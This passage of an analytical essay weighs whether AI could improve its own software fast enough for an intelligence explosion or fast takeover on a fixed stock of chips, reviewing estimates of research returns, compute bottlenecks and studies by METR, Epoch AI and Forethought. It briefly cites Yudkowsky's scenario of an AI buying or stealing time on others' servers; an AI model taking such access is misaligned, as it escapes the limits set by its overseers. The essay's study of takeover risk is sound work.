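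Other estimates vary as widely. Epoch AI estimated 7 million digital workers for all of OpenAI in late 2025, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's compute by a common estimate of the brain's, 10^15 FLOP a second, would instead give about 100,000. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) puts the figure for the whole world at only 6.8 million. One of its methods starts from the roughly $90 billion a year that customers pay AI companies, so it measures the work people currently buy, which may be much less than the chips could do.

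Even 60,000 would be a large research staff. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies employ around 10,000 people in total, not all of them researchers. The number of copies therefore supports the argument for a fast takeover, provided that the AI can do the work. So far, companies use far fewer copies for research than their chips could run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday in its research organisation in mid-August 2026. This figure measures how long agents run, not how much they achieve.

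At 35 tokens a second, the minimum speed in Epoch AI's calculation, about 4.8 million copies could run at once at Abilene, but each would take 19 hours to do a human's eight-hour day of work. If a problem would take one person a year of 250 working days, and each step depended on the one before, a copy working around the clock would need about 200 days. Paying for 2.5 times the speed would cut this to 80 days. If a human workday takes only 240,000 tokens, a copy at the standard speed would finish in 20 days. Because the steps must be done in order, running more copies would not bring any of these times close to a day.

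### What machine research costs

A count of workers leaves out what their research costs. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure, the "expenditure horizon", that includes spending on the AI's tokens, on experiments and on the wages of the human researchers it competes with. AI agents tend to make more progress than human researchers on a small budget and less on a large one. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two would make equal progress.

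METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR concluded that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, based on interviews with two prolific contestants and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each record. It then had six AI models work alone, starting from the March 2026 record, with a budget of up to $10,000 for each run.

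GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains that survived rechecking. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. Their expenditure horizons, the budgets above which human researchers would have got further, were $2,300 and $3,300. These figures depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If a 1% improvement costs people $10,000, Opus 4.8's horizon rises to $14,400, and if it costs $1,000, the horizon falls to $120. But METR puts all the human work on the contest at about $250,000, so the agents' contribution was small on any of these assumptions.

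Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so by Amdahl's law, free tokens for the agents' thinking would have saved at most 30% on those runs. METR attributes part of the experiment cost to its own set-up, which gave each agent constant access to 32 chips. The two human contestants each used $3,000 to $4,000 of computing across all their records, and one said that the bottleneck was ideas. The agents apparently used experiments where people used judgement. METR expects a better set-up to lower the cost but thinks it is unlikely to increase the largest improvement the agents could find.

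One reply is that AI is getting cheaper and better so quickly that results like these soon go out of date. When Anthropic introduced its faster service in February 2026, it charged $150 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 (Willison, 2026). By November, it was charging $40 for the same speed-up on Opus 5.5. The price therefore fell 73% in nine months, for a better model, but the first price may have been high because the service was experimental. The standard price of Opus stayed at $25 from version 4.6 to version 4.8.

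The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model needs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, and reports Anthropic's figure that Opus 5 matches its predecessor's performance with 26% fewer steps on average. Results from a related contest, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, suggest that the newer models are also much better at this kind of research. The contest measured how much of the gap between a starting point and the human record each model could close on its own. GPT-5.5 closed 8%, Opus 4.8 39%, Opus 5 54% and Fable 5 82%, so none of them equalled the record. These figures don't give an expenditure horizon, but they suggest that the low horizons METR found may be out of date.

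Lower inference prices have not made AI research cheap overall, because researchers now use more inference. The median OpenAI researcher uses more than $600 of it a day at list prices, and a tenth of them use more than $7,000. By comparison, an eight-hour day of a researcher's own work costs $1,200 at the $150 an hour that METR assumes for human work.

### Copies that find the same things

Copies of one model all start with the same training, whereas people bring different educations to a problem. METR uses what it calls an apple-picking model to explain why running an agent twice may not double the gain, even if the agent can make more progress than a human for $1,000. An agent can find only certain types of improvement, just as a picker can reach only some of the apples on a tree. By the time a second agent of the same kind runs, the first has already found most of the improvements it could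 make. The more money has already been spent on agents, the less another agent can add, but people can still find the improvements that agents miss.

The speedrun gives some support to this. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its solution, but most were different combinations of the same few settings. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Fable 5's run in the Prime Intellect contest slowed down as the model predicts. It closed about 41% of the gap in the first 24 hours, then took more than seven days to close another 41%. However, harder remaining problems would produce the same slowdown, and METR's human contestants also said good ideas were becoming harder to find.

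Developers can reduce the duplication by giving copies different instructions, starting points or extra training, or by mixing models from several companies. They can also have copies share results, so that a million copies don't all test the same bad idea. Epoch AI expects such sharing to let AI systems accumulate knowledge much faster than people do. But it also makes the copies more likely to choose the same next step. Neither contest tested how much a large team of copies gains over a small one.

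## Software that improves itself on a fixed stock of chips

A developer can also get more research out of a data centre by improving the software. If a new algorithm halves the compute that each copy needs, the chips at Abilene can run twelve million workers instead of six million. If those workers are AI researchers, twice as many can look for the next improvement, which lets the chips run even more of them. Some improvements make each copy more capable rather than reduce the compute it needs, and these also help the search. This loop doesn't require new chips, so it is the main reason to think that an intelligence explosion could proceed faster than the supply of hardware grows.

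Writers have given this idea and related ones many names. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the terms from Good onwards and finds that most appeared in only one publication. "Software intelligence explosion" is one of the few that caught on.

Thorstad points out that ideas get harder to find. Whether progress speeds up depends on how much harder they get, because a doubled staff makes the next improvement sooner only if that improvement takes less than twice as much work as the last one.

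### Neutrons and recalcitrance

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) treats self-improvement as an investment problem in which the size of the return is what matters. An AI can invest its thinking in better algorithms or more computing power, which then give it more thinking to invest.

Yudkowsky explains the idea with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction in a pile depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. It grows if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1. Fermi's pile reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow only because the pile could not sustain itself without the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that came late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases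 immediately, had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, each round would have multiplied the neutrons by the same amount but taken far less time, and they would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky borrows the nuclear physics term "prompt critical" for an AI that can reinvest its gains quickly without first building new chip factories, which correspond to slow neutrons in the analogy. He does not assume a fixed stock of chips, because the quick investments in his example include buying or stealing time on other people's servers as well as rewriting the AI's own software.

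The paper describes what might happen at different returns. In an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more computing, and a million copies of von Neumann achieve little more than one. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually speeds up the world economy and no single system matters much. In an explosion, one system improves itself so far and so fast that it can design its own molecular factories. Yudkowsky thought an explosion likely, but did not offer the reactor as evidence for it. He wanted people on each side to write down the return they expected and say which historical facts would prove them wrong.

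A year later, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* put the same question as a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort put into improving the system, whether by people or by the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the system does nearly all of its own design work, optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially, by the same percentage each month. That percentage rises if recalcitrance falls as the system improves, as in the 18-month model that Thorstad criticised, and shrinks if recalcitrance rises.

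The fraction makes the disagreement clear, but nobody has a unit for recalcitrance or intelligence. Economists who study research had already been measuring a similar quantity that has units.

### The threshold at r = 1

Software efficiency, S, is the amount of research that a fixed set of chips can do. R is all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. The returns to software research, r, are the number of times S doubles when R doubles once, so S grows in proportion to R^r.

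For S to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before it. If AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed, the pace of research is proportional to S, so the next doubling starts with researchers who get through twice as much work per day. Dividing the extra work by the extra pace gives the change in time:

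time for a doubling / time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

At r = 1 the work and the pace both double, so every doubling takes equally long. Progress slows down if r is below 1, because the work grows faster than the pace, and accelerates if r is above 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Time for each doubling relative to the last | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Twenty doublings (about a millionfold) | Endless doublings |
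|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 1.15 | 21 months | 8.8 years | never finish |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months | 20 months | never finish |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months | 8.3 months | 9.2 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months | 3.4 months | 3.4 months |

The last column has software becoming infinitely good after nine months, which is impossible. No algorithm will ever run an expert mind on a pocket calculator, so the formula must stop applying before that point.

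The length of the first doubling matters as much as r does. If it takes a week instead of a month, software with an r of 0.83 still improves a thousandfold in under five months, even though each doubling takes longer than the last. If it takes a year, software with an r of 1.2 needs more than six years for the same gain. A fast takeover therefore does not strictly require r to be above 1, but it does require enough doublings before progress becomes too slow, and nobody knows how many would be enough.

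### Measuring r

The usual way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over the same period. It is hard to find a field with good records of both.

Computer chess is the closest example. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure how much each new version improves its playing strength. The researchers converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have produced the same improvement, and measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. This gave an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the threshold of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error away. The number of tests is also a questionable measure of thinking, because it reflects experiments on computers at least as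 much as the ideas behind them.

Epoch AI also estimated r for computer vision, for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and for two kinds of program that solve logical and planning problems. The median was above 1 in all four, but none of the differences from 1 were statistically significant. Each estimate uses a single average growth rate for efficiency and a count of published authors for effort, and Epoch AI gives more weight to its estimate for chess. Some of the measures also differ from the S in the formula. The vision data track the compute needed to train a model, whereas the loop depends on the compute needed to run one.

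For the US economy as a whole, the estimate of r is only about 0.25 to 0.32, so software is a much better candidate for an explosion than research in general. But hardware and software have improved at similar rates, perhaps because bigger computers let researchers try more complicated algorithms. If so, part of the measured return to research effort came from new chips, and would disappear when the stock of chips stopped growing.

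Other estimates are mostly higher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published values. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025), which made r central to the recent debate, put r between 1 and 4. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) got 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Unusually, its range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies wholly above the threshold. Ho and Whitfill nevertheless regard the data as weak and the models behind such estimates as badly specified, and want targeted experiments instead. One reader replied that studying the research tasks AI has to take over, and what stops it from doing them, would be even better.

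Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, is the clearest example of how much judgement goes into a value of r. They start from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers, and then adjust that figure step by step.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
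|---|---|
| Starting value from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the main training run too | 4 |
| Experiment compute would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would have no larger machines to design new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns would have worsened by 2030 | 1.2 |

Most of these steps are informed guesses. The second row has the largest effect, because it doubles r. It rests on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, from which Davidson and Houlden infer how many extra workers a more capable worker is worth. Without that row, the other adjustments would bring r to about 0.6, and progress would slow down. Davidson and Houlden separately estimate r at 1 to 2 when counting only gains in how efficiently AI runs, but that estimate does not include the reductions in the last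 three rows.

They end with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which is wide enough to hold both a fizzle and an explosion.

### How many years of progress fit into one

Davidson and Houlden feed this range into a simulation. It begins when an AI company can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Although this provides 900 times as much thinking, they expect software to improve only about eight times faster than in 2020–2024, with a range from 2 to 32. They cite a survey of five AI researchers, whose average answer implied a speed-up of about 10 times when they were asked about the total, and about 28 times when they were asked about each source of speed-up separately. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure partly because less capable AI would already have found many of the easy improvements. They assume software has recently doubled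 every three months, so the first doubling after automation would take about eleven days.

Forethought's formula also weakens the feedback. In the derivation above, doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the pace of research. Forethought assumes that it raises the pace by only about 23%, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts and share the same experiment compute. This multiplies the exponent in the formula by 0.3, so with r at 1.2, each doubling takes 97% as long as the last instead of 89%.

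This makes the threshold matter less. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings now take about 8.6 months at an r of 1.2 and about 12.2 months at 0.83, compared with 6.3 and 21 months under the simpler formula. When feedback is weak, the outcome over a thousandfold improvement depends mostly on the initial speed-up and little on whether progress is slowly accelerating or slowly decelerating.

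The simulation also includes a ceiling on software efficiency, which Davidson and Houlden guess is six to sixteen orders of magnitude above the starting level. They base this range on a comparison between AI training and human learning. A person's lifetime of learning takes perhaps 10^24 FLOP, while training the first AI able to automate AI research might take 10^28, which leaves four orders of magnitude before AI learns as efficiently as people do. They then add room for better data and better learning methods than the brain's. In the model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the ceiling. In the middle case, r starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance, at which point progress starts to slow.

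The results are in years of AI progress at recent rates:

| Progress from software alone | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to more compute. Three years' worth of AI progress from software alone would therefore require six years' worth of software progress. That corresponds to a thousandfold increase in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. OpenAI took about three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT. Another advance of that size, starting from AI that already matched expert researchers, could well produce a system that was superhuman in many fields. Davidson and Houlden don't estimate whether such a system could take over the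 world.

They expect progress averaged over a year to stay below 30 times the recent pace unless someone discovers a radically different approach to AI. This is much slower than the shortest forecasts. Bostrom thought it plausible that AI could go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks, and Yudkowsky's 2013 paper allowed for a transition in seconds. But the model extrapolates progress smoothly and leaves out sudden breakthroughs, so it could hardly have produced an explosion lasting seconds. It also leaves out the possibility that current methods stop working soon after automation.

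The simulation leaves out new chips, which would probably keep arriving and speed up progress. It also leaves out pauses to check whether the company's systems are safe or to let its staff understand them, which would slow progress down. The model also assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of exactly 1 between thinking and experiment compute. This number measures how well one input can replace another. At 1, more thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments, although with diminishing returns, whereas below 1 the scarcer input ends up limiting the result.

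Davidson and Houlden call the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and trust its percentages to one significant figure at most. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude. Two METR researchers, who wrote a paper with seven other economists on how AI might speed up its own development, also list many ways an acceleration could fizzle out. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, which is what r is meant to measure.

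### Capability and efficiency

All these models add up research effort as if one kind could always substitute for another. Tadepalli objects that they imply that enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Adding more copies of a mediocre AI would likewise not help with any work that was beyond all of them.

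Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into tasks and separates progress in capability, the share of tasks AI can do, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work a unit of compute does on those tasks. The numbers of human researchers and chips are fixed. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, so no amount of work on one task makes up for leaving another undone.

If efficiency improves but capability does not, AI becomes abundant on the tasks it can do, while people hold everything up on the rest. Let h be the share of tasks that only humans can do. Even unlimited AI labour can then multiply the output of the human staff by no more than

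1 / h^(1/(1 − σ))

With Tadepalli's central σ value of 0.61, the limit is about 6 when humans must do half the tasks and about 370 when they must do a tenth. Amdahl's law would give 2 and 10. Tadepalli's limits are higher because a σ above 0 lets plentiful work on some tasks partly make up for scarce work on others.

If capability improves but efficiency does not, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to cover all of them. The number of AI workers stays the same, and since ideas keep getting harder to find, progress slows. A software intelligence explosion needs both kinds of progress, and each has its own version of r, which has to be above 1.

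Tadepalli estimates that each year recently, the efficiency of running AI at a fixed level of performance has grown about 2.5-fold and research staff at leading companies about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first growth rate by that of the second (0.92 / 0.86) gives a return of 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software. He infers from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. This gives a return of 3.45, far above the threshold.

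The inference about task lengths is shaky because only 15 of the 96 tasks behind it took people more than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours. If the long projects that make up much of research follow a different pattern, the return could be much lower. The 95% interval is 0.60 to 8.22 for the return and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency, so either condition might fail.

To combine these uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values for the inputs. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of draws, which produces an explosion in the model. In another 37%, only capability improved fast enough. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the input ranges, which were chosen to cover the published evidence.

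Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of draws. Lowering it by about 6% from the central estimate would prevent the explosion. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

Efficiency progress is also the input on which researchers disagree most. Tadepalli averages four estimates. One, which gets half the weight, comes from the falling price of running openly available models. Used alone, it would put the efficiency return at about 1.36. Another comes from researchers who retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of the scale of computing. The rest depended on models getting bigger. On that estimate alone, the return would be about 0.1 and there would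 be no software intelligence explosion. Although it measures the efficiency of training models and not of running them, this estimate should worry believers in such an explosion most, because it suggests that much of the apparent improvement in software depended on having more hardware.

The model could be too pessimistic. In it, AI never fully automates research, and superhuman ability at a task, such as choosing which ideas to pursue, only makes the AI more efficient at that task. The model therefore doesn't cover an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement.

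The model's treatment of compute probably makes it too optimistic. It includes only inference compute, which runs the AI researchers. Tadepalli states that it leaves out training and experiment compute, and that a shortage of either could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held. Counting experiment compute as an input gives his highest value for the growth of research inputs, 1.15 instead of 0.86. If nothing else changes, that value lowers the efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.80.

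## Experiments, training runs and data as limits on self-improvement

Every trial training run occupies chips, so a developer with a fixed stock of them could have millions of brilliant AI researchers and still have to ration their experiments. This is a strong objection to fast self-improvement because it holds however clever, fast and numerous the researchers are. Some people who expect rapid progress accept part of it. A commenter on Epoch AI's newsletter points out that *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years, already assumes that experiment compute is a bottleneck.

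Other inputs could also run short. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures the strength of self-improvement by multiplying the effect of better software on models by the effect of better models on the search for software, so a weakness in either effect weakens the whole loop. When compute for experiments is scarce, capable models find fewer improvements, and when training compute or data is scarce, better software does less for the next model. The paper's rough calibration suggests that the loop is still too weak to keep accelerating by itself, though it is getting stronger.

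### How far thinking can replace experiments

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution. Tom Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), where he states the objection and then tries to answer it. With equal weights on the two inputs, the formula is

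Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, human and AI together. All three are multiples of today's level, so each of them equals 1 today. Now keep compute at 1 and let labour grow without limit. If σ is below 1, then ρ is negative and L^ρ shrinks to nothing, which leaves

largest possible speed-up = (½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(σ/(1 − σ))

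At σ = 0.8 the exponent is 4 and the ceiling is 16. The ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1, where it disappears:

| σ | 1,000 times the labour | 1,000,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. At σ = 0.8, raising that weight to three quarters lowers the ceiling from 16 to about 3, and reducing it to one quarter raises the ceiling to 256.

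Estimates of σ for labour and machinery in the rest of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap the speed-up at somewhere between 2 and 100 times. Epoch AI used an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing to argue that a software-only acceleration would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Once research reaches a maximum pace, software progress slows, because ideas keep getting harder to find and each improvement takes longer than the last. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the exact condition for an explosion, which depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires software to become so much easier to improve as it improves that a constant number of human researchers could set one off without AI help. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly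 implausible. If σ is above 1, whether an explosion occurs depends on the returns to research.

### What four companies spent

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ. Their method assumes that companies buy the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for a given amount of research. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. A company with a σ of 0.5 would then give each researcher about 1.4 times as much compute, while one with a σ of 2 would give each researcher four times as much. Past prices and purchases should therefore make it possible to estimate σ. Whitfill and Wu collected this data for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

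They first used research compute as the input and estimated σ at 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes, with no ceiling. They then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, measured as its research compute divided by the compute it used to train its own models, and estimated σ at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

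The difference comes from prices. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as happens when one input can replace the other. But frontier models grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If experiments are the true input, companies were spending a growing share of their money on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

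The data are very limited, with only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and for many of the years Whitfill and Wu had to piece wages together from job advertisements and salary websites. They had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year. It also means that when the second calculation holds training compute constant, research compute is constant too, so only headcount and prices remain as explanatory variables.

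Denain and Wu later made a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which only about a tenth of research and development compute went into final training runs. A wrong ratio would not affect the near-zero result if the ratio had stayed the same for a decade, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

The high estimate is fragile too. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10, when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute. The lower figure is on the other side of the threshold, and with equal weights it implies a ceiling of roughly 300, although they describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check. The study is more useful for showing that the answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

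### Davidson's replies

Davidson gives little weight to estimates of σ from other industries because they are hard to make and typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to machinery varied by a factor of about two. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to σ = 1, the value in Forethought's own simulation.

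Estimates also tend to be higher when economists look at longer periods. A factory that hires a thousand extra people has too few machines for them this year, but over decades companies invent methods that suit the workers and machines they have. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. But the reorganisation itself requires research, because somebody has to check that the new experiments, which use less compute, predict the results of those that use more, and this means running some of the larger ones. Davidson also gives a deliberately extreme example, in which unlimited AIs replace computer experiments by doing the arithmetic themselves. This would not solve a shortage of chips, because the AIs also run on chips, and a language model uses vastly more operations to multiply two numbers than a chip does when it multiplies them directly.

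Most economic studies look at what happens when a company has more workers, but an intelligence explosion would also make the workers smarter. A good researcher may learn from one experiment what a poor one would need ten to learn. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee rather than its typical one. If that is roughly right, manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research, because better staff alone would exceed the fivefold limit that σ = 0.7 implies. However, this evidence consists of eight guesses about differences among humans.

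Davidson also finds such a low maximum speed-up hard to believe, because unlimited researchers of unlimited ability could run smaller experiments, abandon failures early, tune every layer of the software and find much better algorithms. He considers a maximum below 10 implausible and doubts one below 30, which puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. He draws on conversations with AI researchers, none of whom has seen such a situation, and acknowledges that a sceptic could simply accept the low maximum.

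Davidson's reply about the number of experiments rests on more than judgement. Research needs experiments, and when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many trials of a model of given ability. The number of experiments, which the objection treats as fixed, would therefore grow as the software improved. A sceptic can answer that only trials close in size to the largest models count, and that these don't become more numerous. Davidson thinks that if this were right, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so fewer near-frontier trials were possible, yet progress did not slow. This is good evidence against a tight limit, but it is weakened because research staffs grew quickly over the same years and growth in the models itself produced some of the measured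 progress.

Finally, the formula assumes that research stalls when any one input stalls. Davidson points out that a developer needs only one route to better AI that avoids the shortage. The developer might extrapolate from small trials, train models on data they generate themselves, or improve the scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and memory. A critic who relies on the bottleneck has to show that all of these fail. But a route that works for the first tenfold improvement may stop working before the second, and switching routes would itself require trials.

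Davidson's final estimate is a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute by five orders of magnitude in under a year. He expects bottlenecks to matter little while AI labour is ten to a thousand times the human contribution, but a great deal once it is a hundred thousand times. A comparison of two models supports this. In Forethought's simulation, which assumes σ = 1 but also a heavy loss from duplicated effort, 900 times as much thinking makes software progress about eight times as fast. The formula above gives the same speed-up at σ = 0.8. With a million times as much thinking, the simulation's rule would give a speed-up of about 60, and the formula only 14. Observers therefore could not tell from the speed of an acceleration's first months whether a ceiling lay ahead.

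### Improvements that pay off only at scale

Learning from small experiments works only if small and large models respond to a change in similar ways. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, identifies this as a crux in the debate over a software intelligence explosion.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared two designs for language models. LSTM networks, a leading design until 2017, read text in order and carry a running memory of it. Transformers, which replaced them and underlie nearly all of today's leading models, let each word draw directly on the other words in a passage. Gundlach and colleagues trained small versions of both and measured how much more compute the LSTM needed to predict text as well as the transformer. It needed 6.3 times as much at around 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as much at around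 3×10^16 FLOP, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the transformer's advantage by about 2.6. If this trend held at all scales, the two designs would be equally good at 10^13 FLOP, and the transformer would be more than ten thousand times as efficient at 10^23. That is a very long extrapolation, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that more thorough tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with model size by testing several sizes, all far too small to be useful, and looking at the trend. A researcher who could run only tiny trials might still have seen no reason to pursue the transformer. AI researchers could also test several sizes and look at the trend, and a fixed stock of chips would not confine them to tiny trials. A company that can put 10^27 FLOP into one training run can instead run a thousand trials of 10^24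 FLOP each.

Changes that look equal or better in small trials but turn out worse in large ones are harder to deal with. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended a way of dividing extra compute between a bigger model and more training text. Later researchers found that they had misjudged the balance, partly because their models were too small. Hoffmann and colleagues published the correction in 2022, in work known as Chinchilla, after their model. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the gap between the two recommendations first narrows as compute increases and then widens, and that on the largest runs the old one wastes nearly nine tenths of the compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study which found that removing low-quality text from the training data helps small models but harms sufficiently large ones. An AI researcher with excellent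 judgement might foresee such reversals, but otherwise it would have to run large trials to find them.

Even after an algorithm of this kind has been found, its benefit stops growing if compute stops growing. By the same calculations, the leading models of 2025 were about 21,400 times more efficient than an LSTM. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that the same discoveries would have brought only a 155-fold gain if every training run had been held at 10^18 FLOP, with most of that gain coming from the switch to transformers. Efficiency would have doubled about every thirteen months instead of about every seven. The true effect of holding compute fixed may be larger, because Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token, as a constant twofold gain. Two other studies put that gain at 7 and 20 times and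 found that it grows with compute.

In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson concedes that if algorithmic progress would go half as fast with training compute held constant, the estimate of r should be halved too, and that this could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion. Halving the central value of 1.2 would give 0.6, well below the threshold. However, Davidson and Houlden had already lowered r for this reason before arriving at 1.2, so lowering it again would largely count the same effect twice.

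The evidence on scale can also support the opposite conclusion. If each level of compute makes new algorithms worth using, an explosion that began with much larger data centres might allow discoveries that no researcher could have made in the past. Forethought draws both conclusions and leaves the matter open. But the evidence does undermine any forecast that assumes software would keep improving at its historical rate after the supply of chips had stopped growing.

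### If the supply of compute grows more slowly

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models an extreme case of the bottleneck. In its main model, only experiment compute produces better algorithms, and extra researchers, human or AI, add nothing. The growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, is then proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the horizon.

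They checked one part of this with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of AI models whose members differ in training compute but share the same algorithms. Within each family, the time horizon rose with compute roughly as their model requires, over about four orders of magnitude. They then put OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, into their model. In the resulting forecast, AI that succeeds half the time at tasks taking people a month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that succeeds 80% of the time arrives seven years later than on the simple trend.

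These delays are not evidence against a software intelligence explosion, because the model assumes from the start that one won't happen, as Whitfill and colleagues say. The historical record also can't show that compute alone was responsible for past progress, since staff and compute grew together. The forecast dates may be too late, because they extend a trend in which the horizon doubled every seven months, and it has doubled considerably faster since 2023. The forecast is most useful as a description of what would happen if the critics are right. AI would still improve, at a pace set by the construction of data centres, which outsiders could observe.

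### The time a training run takes

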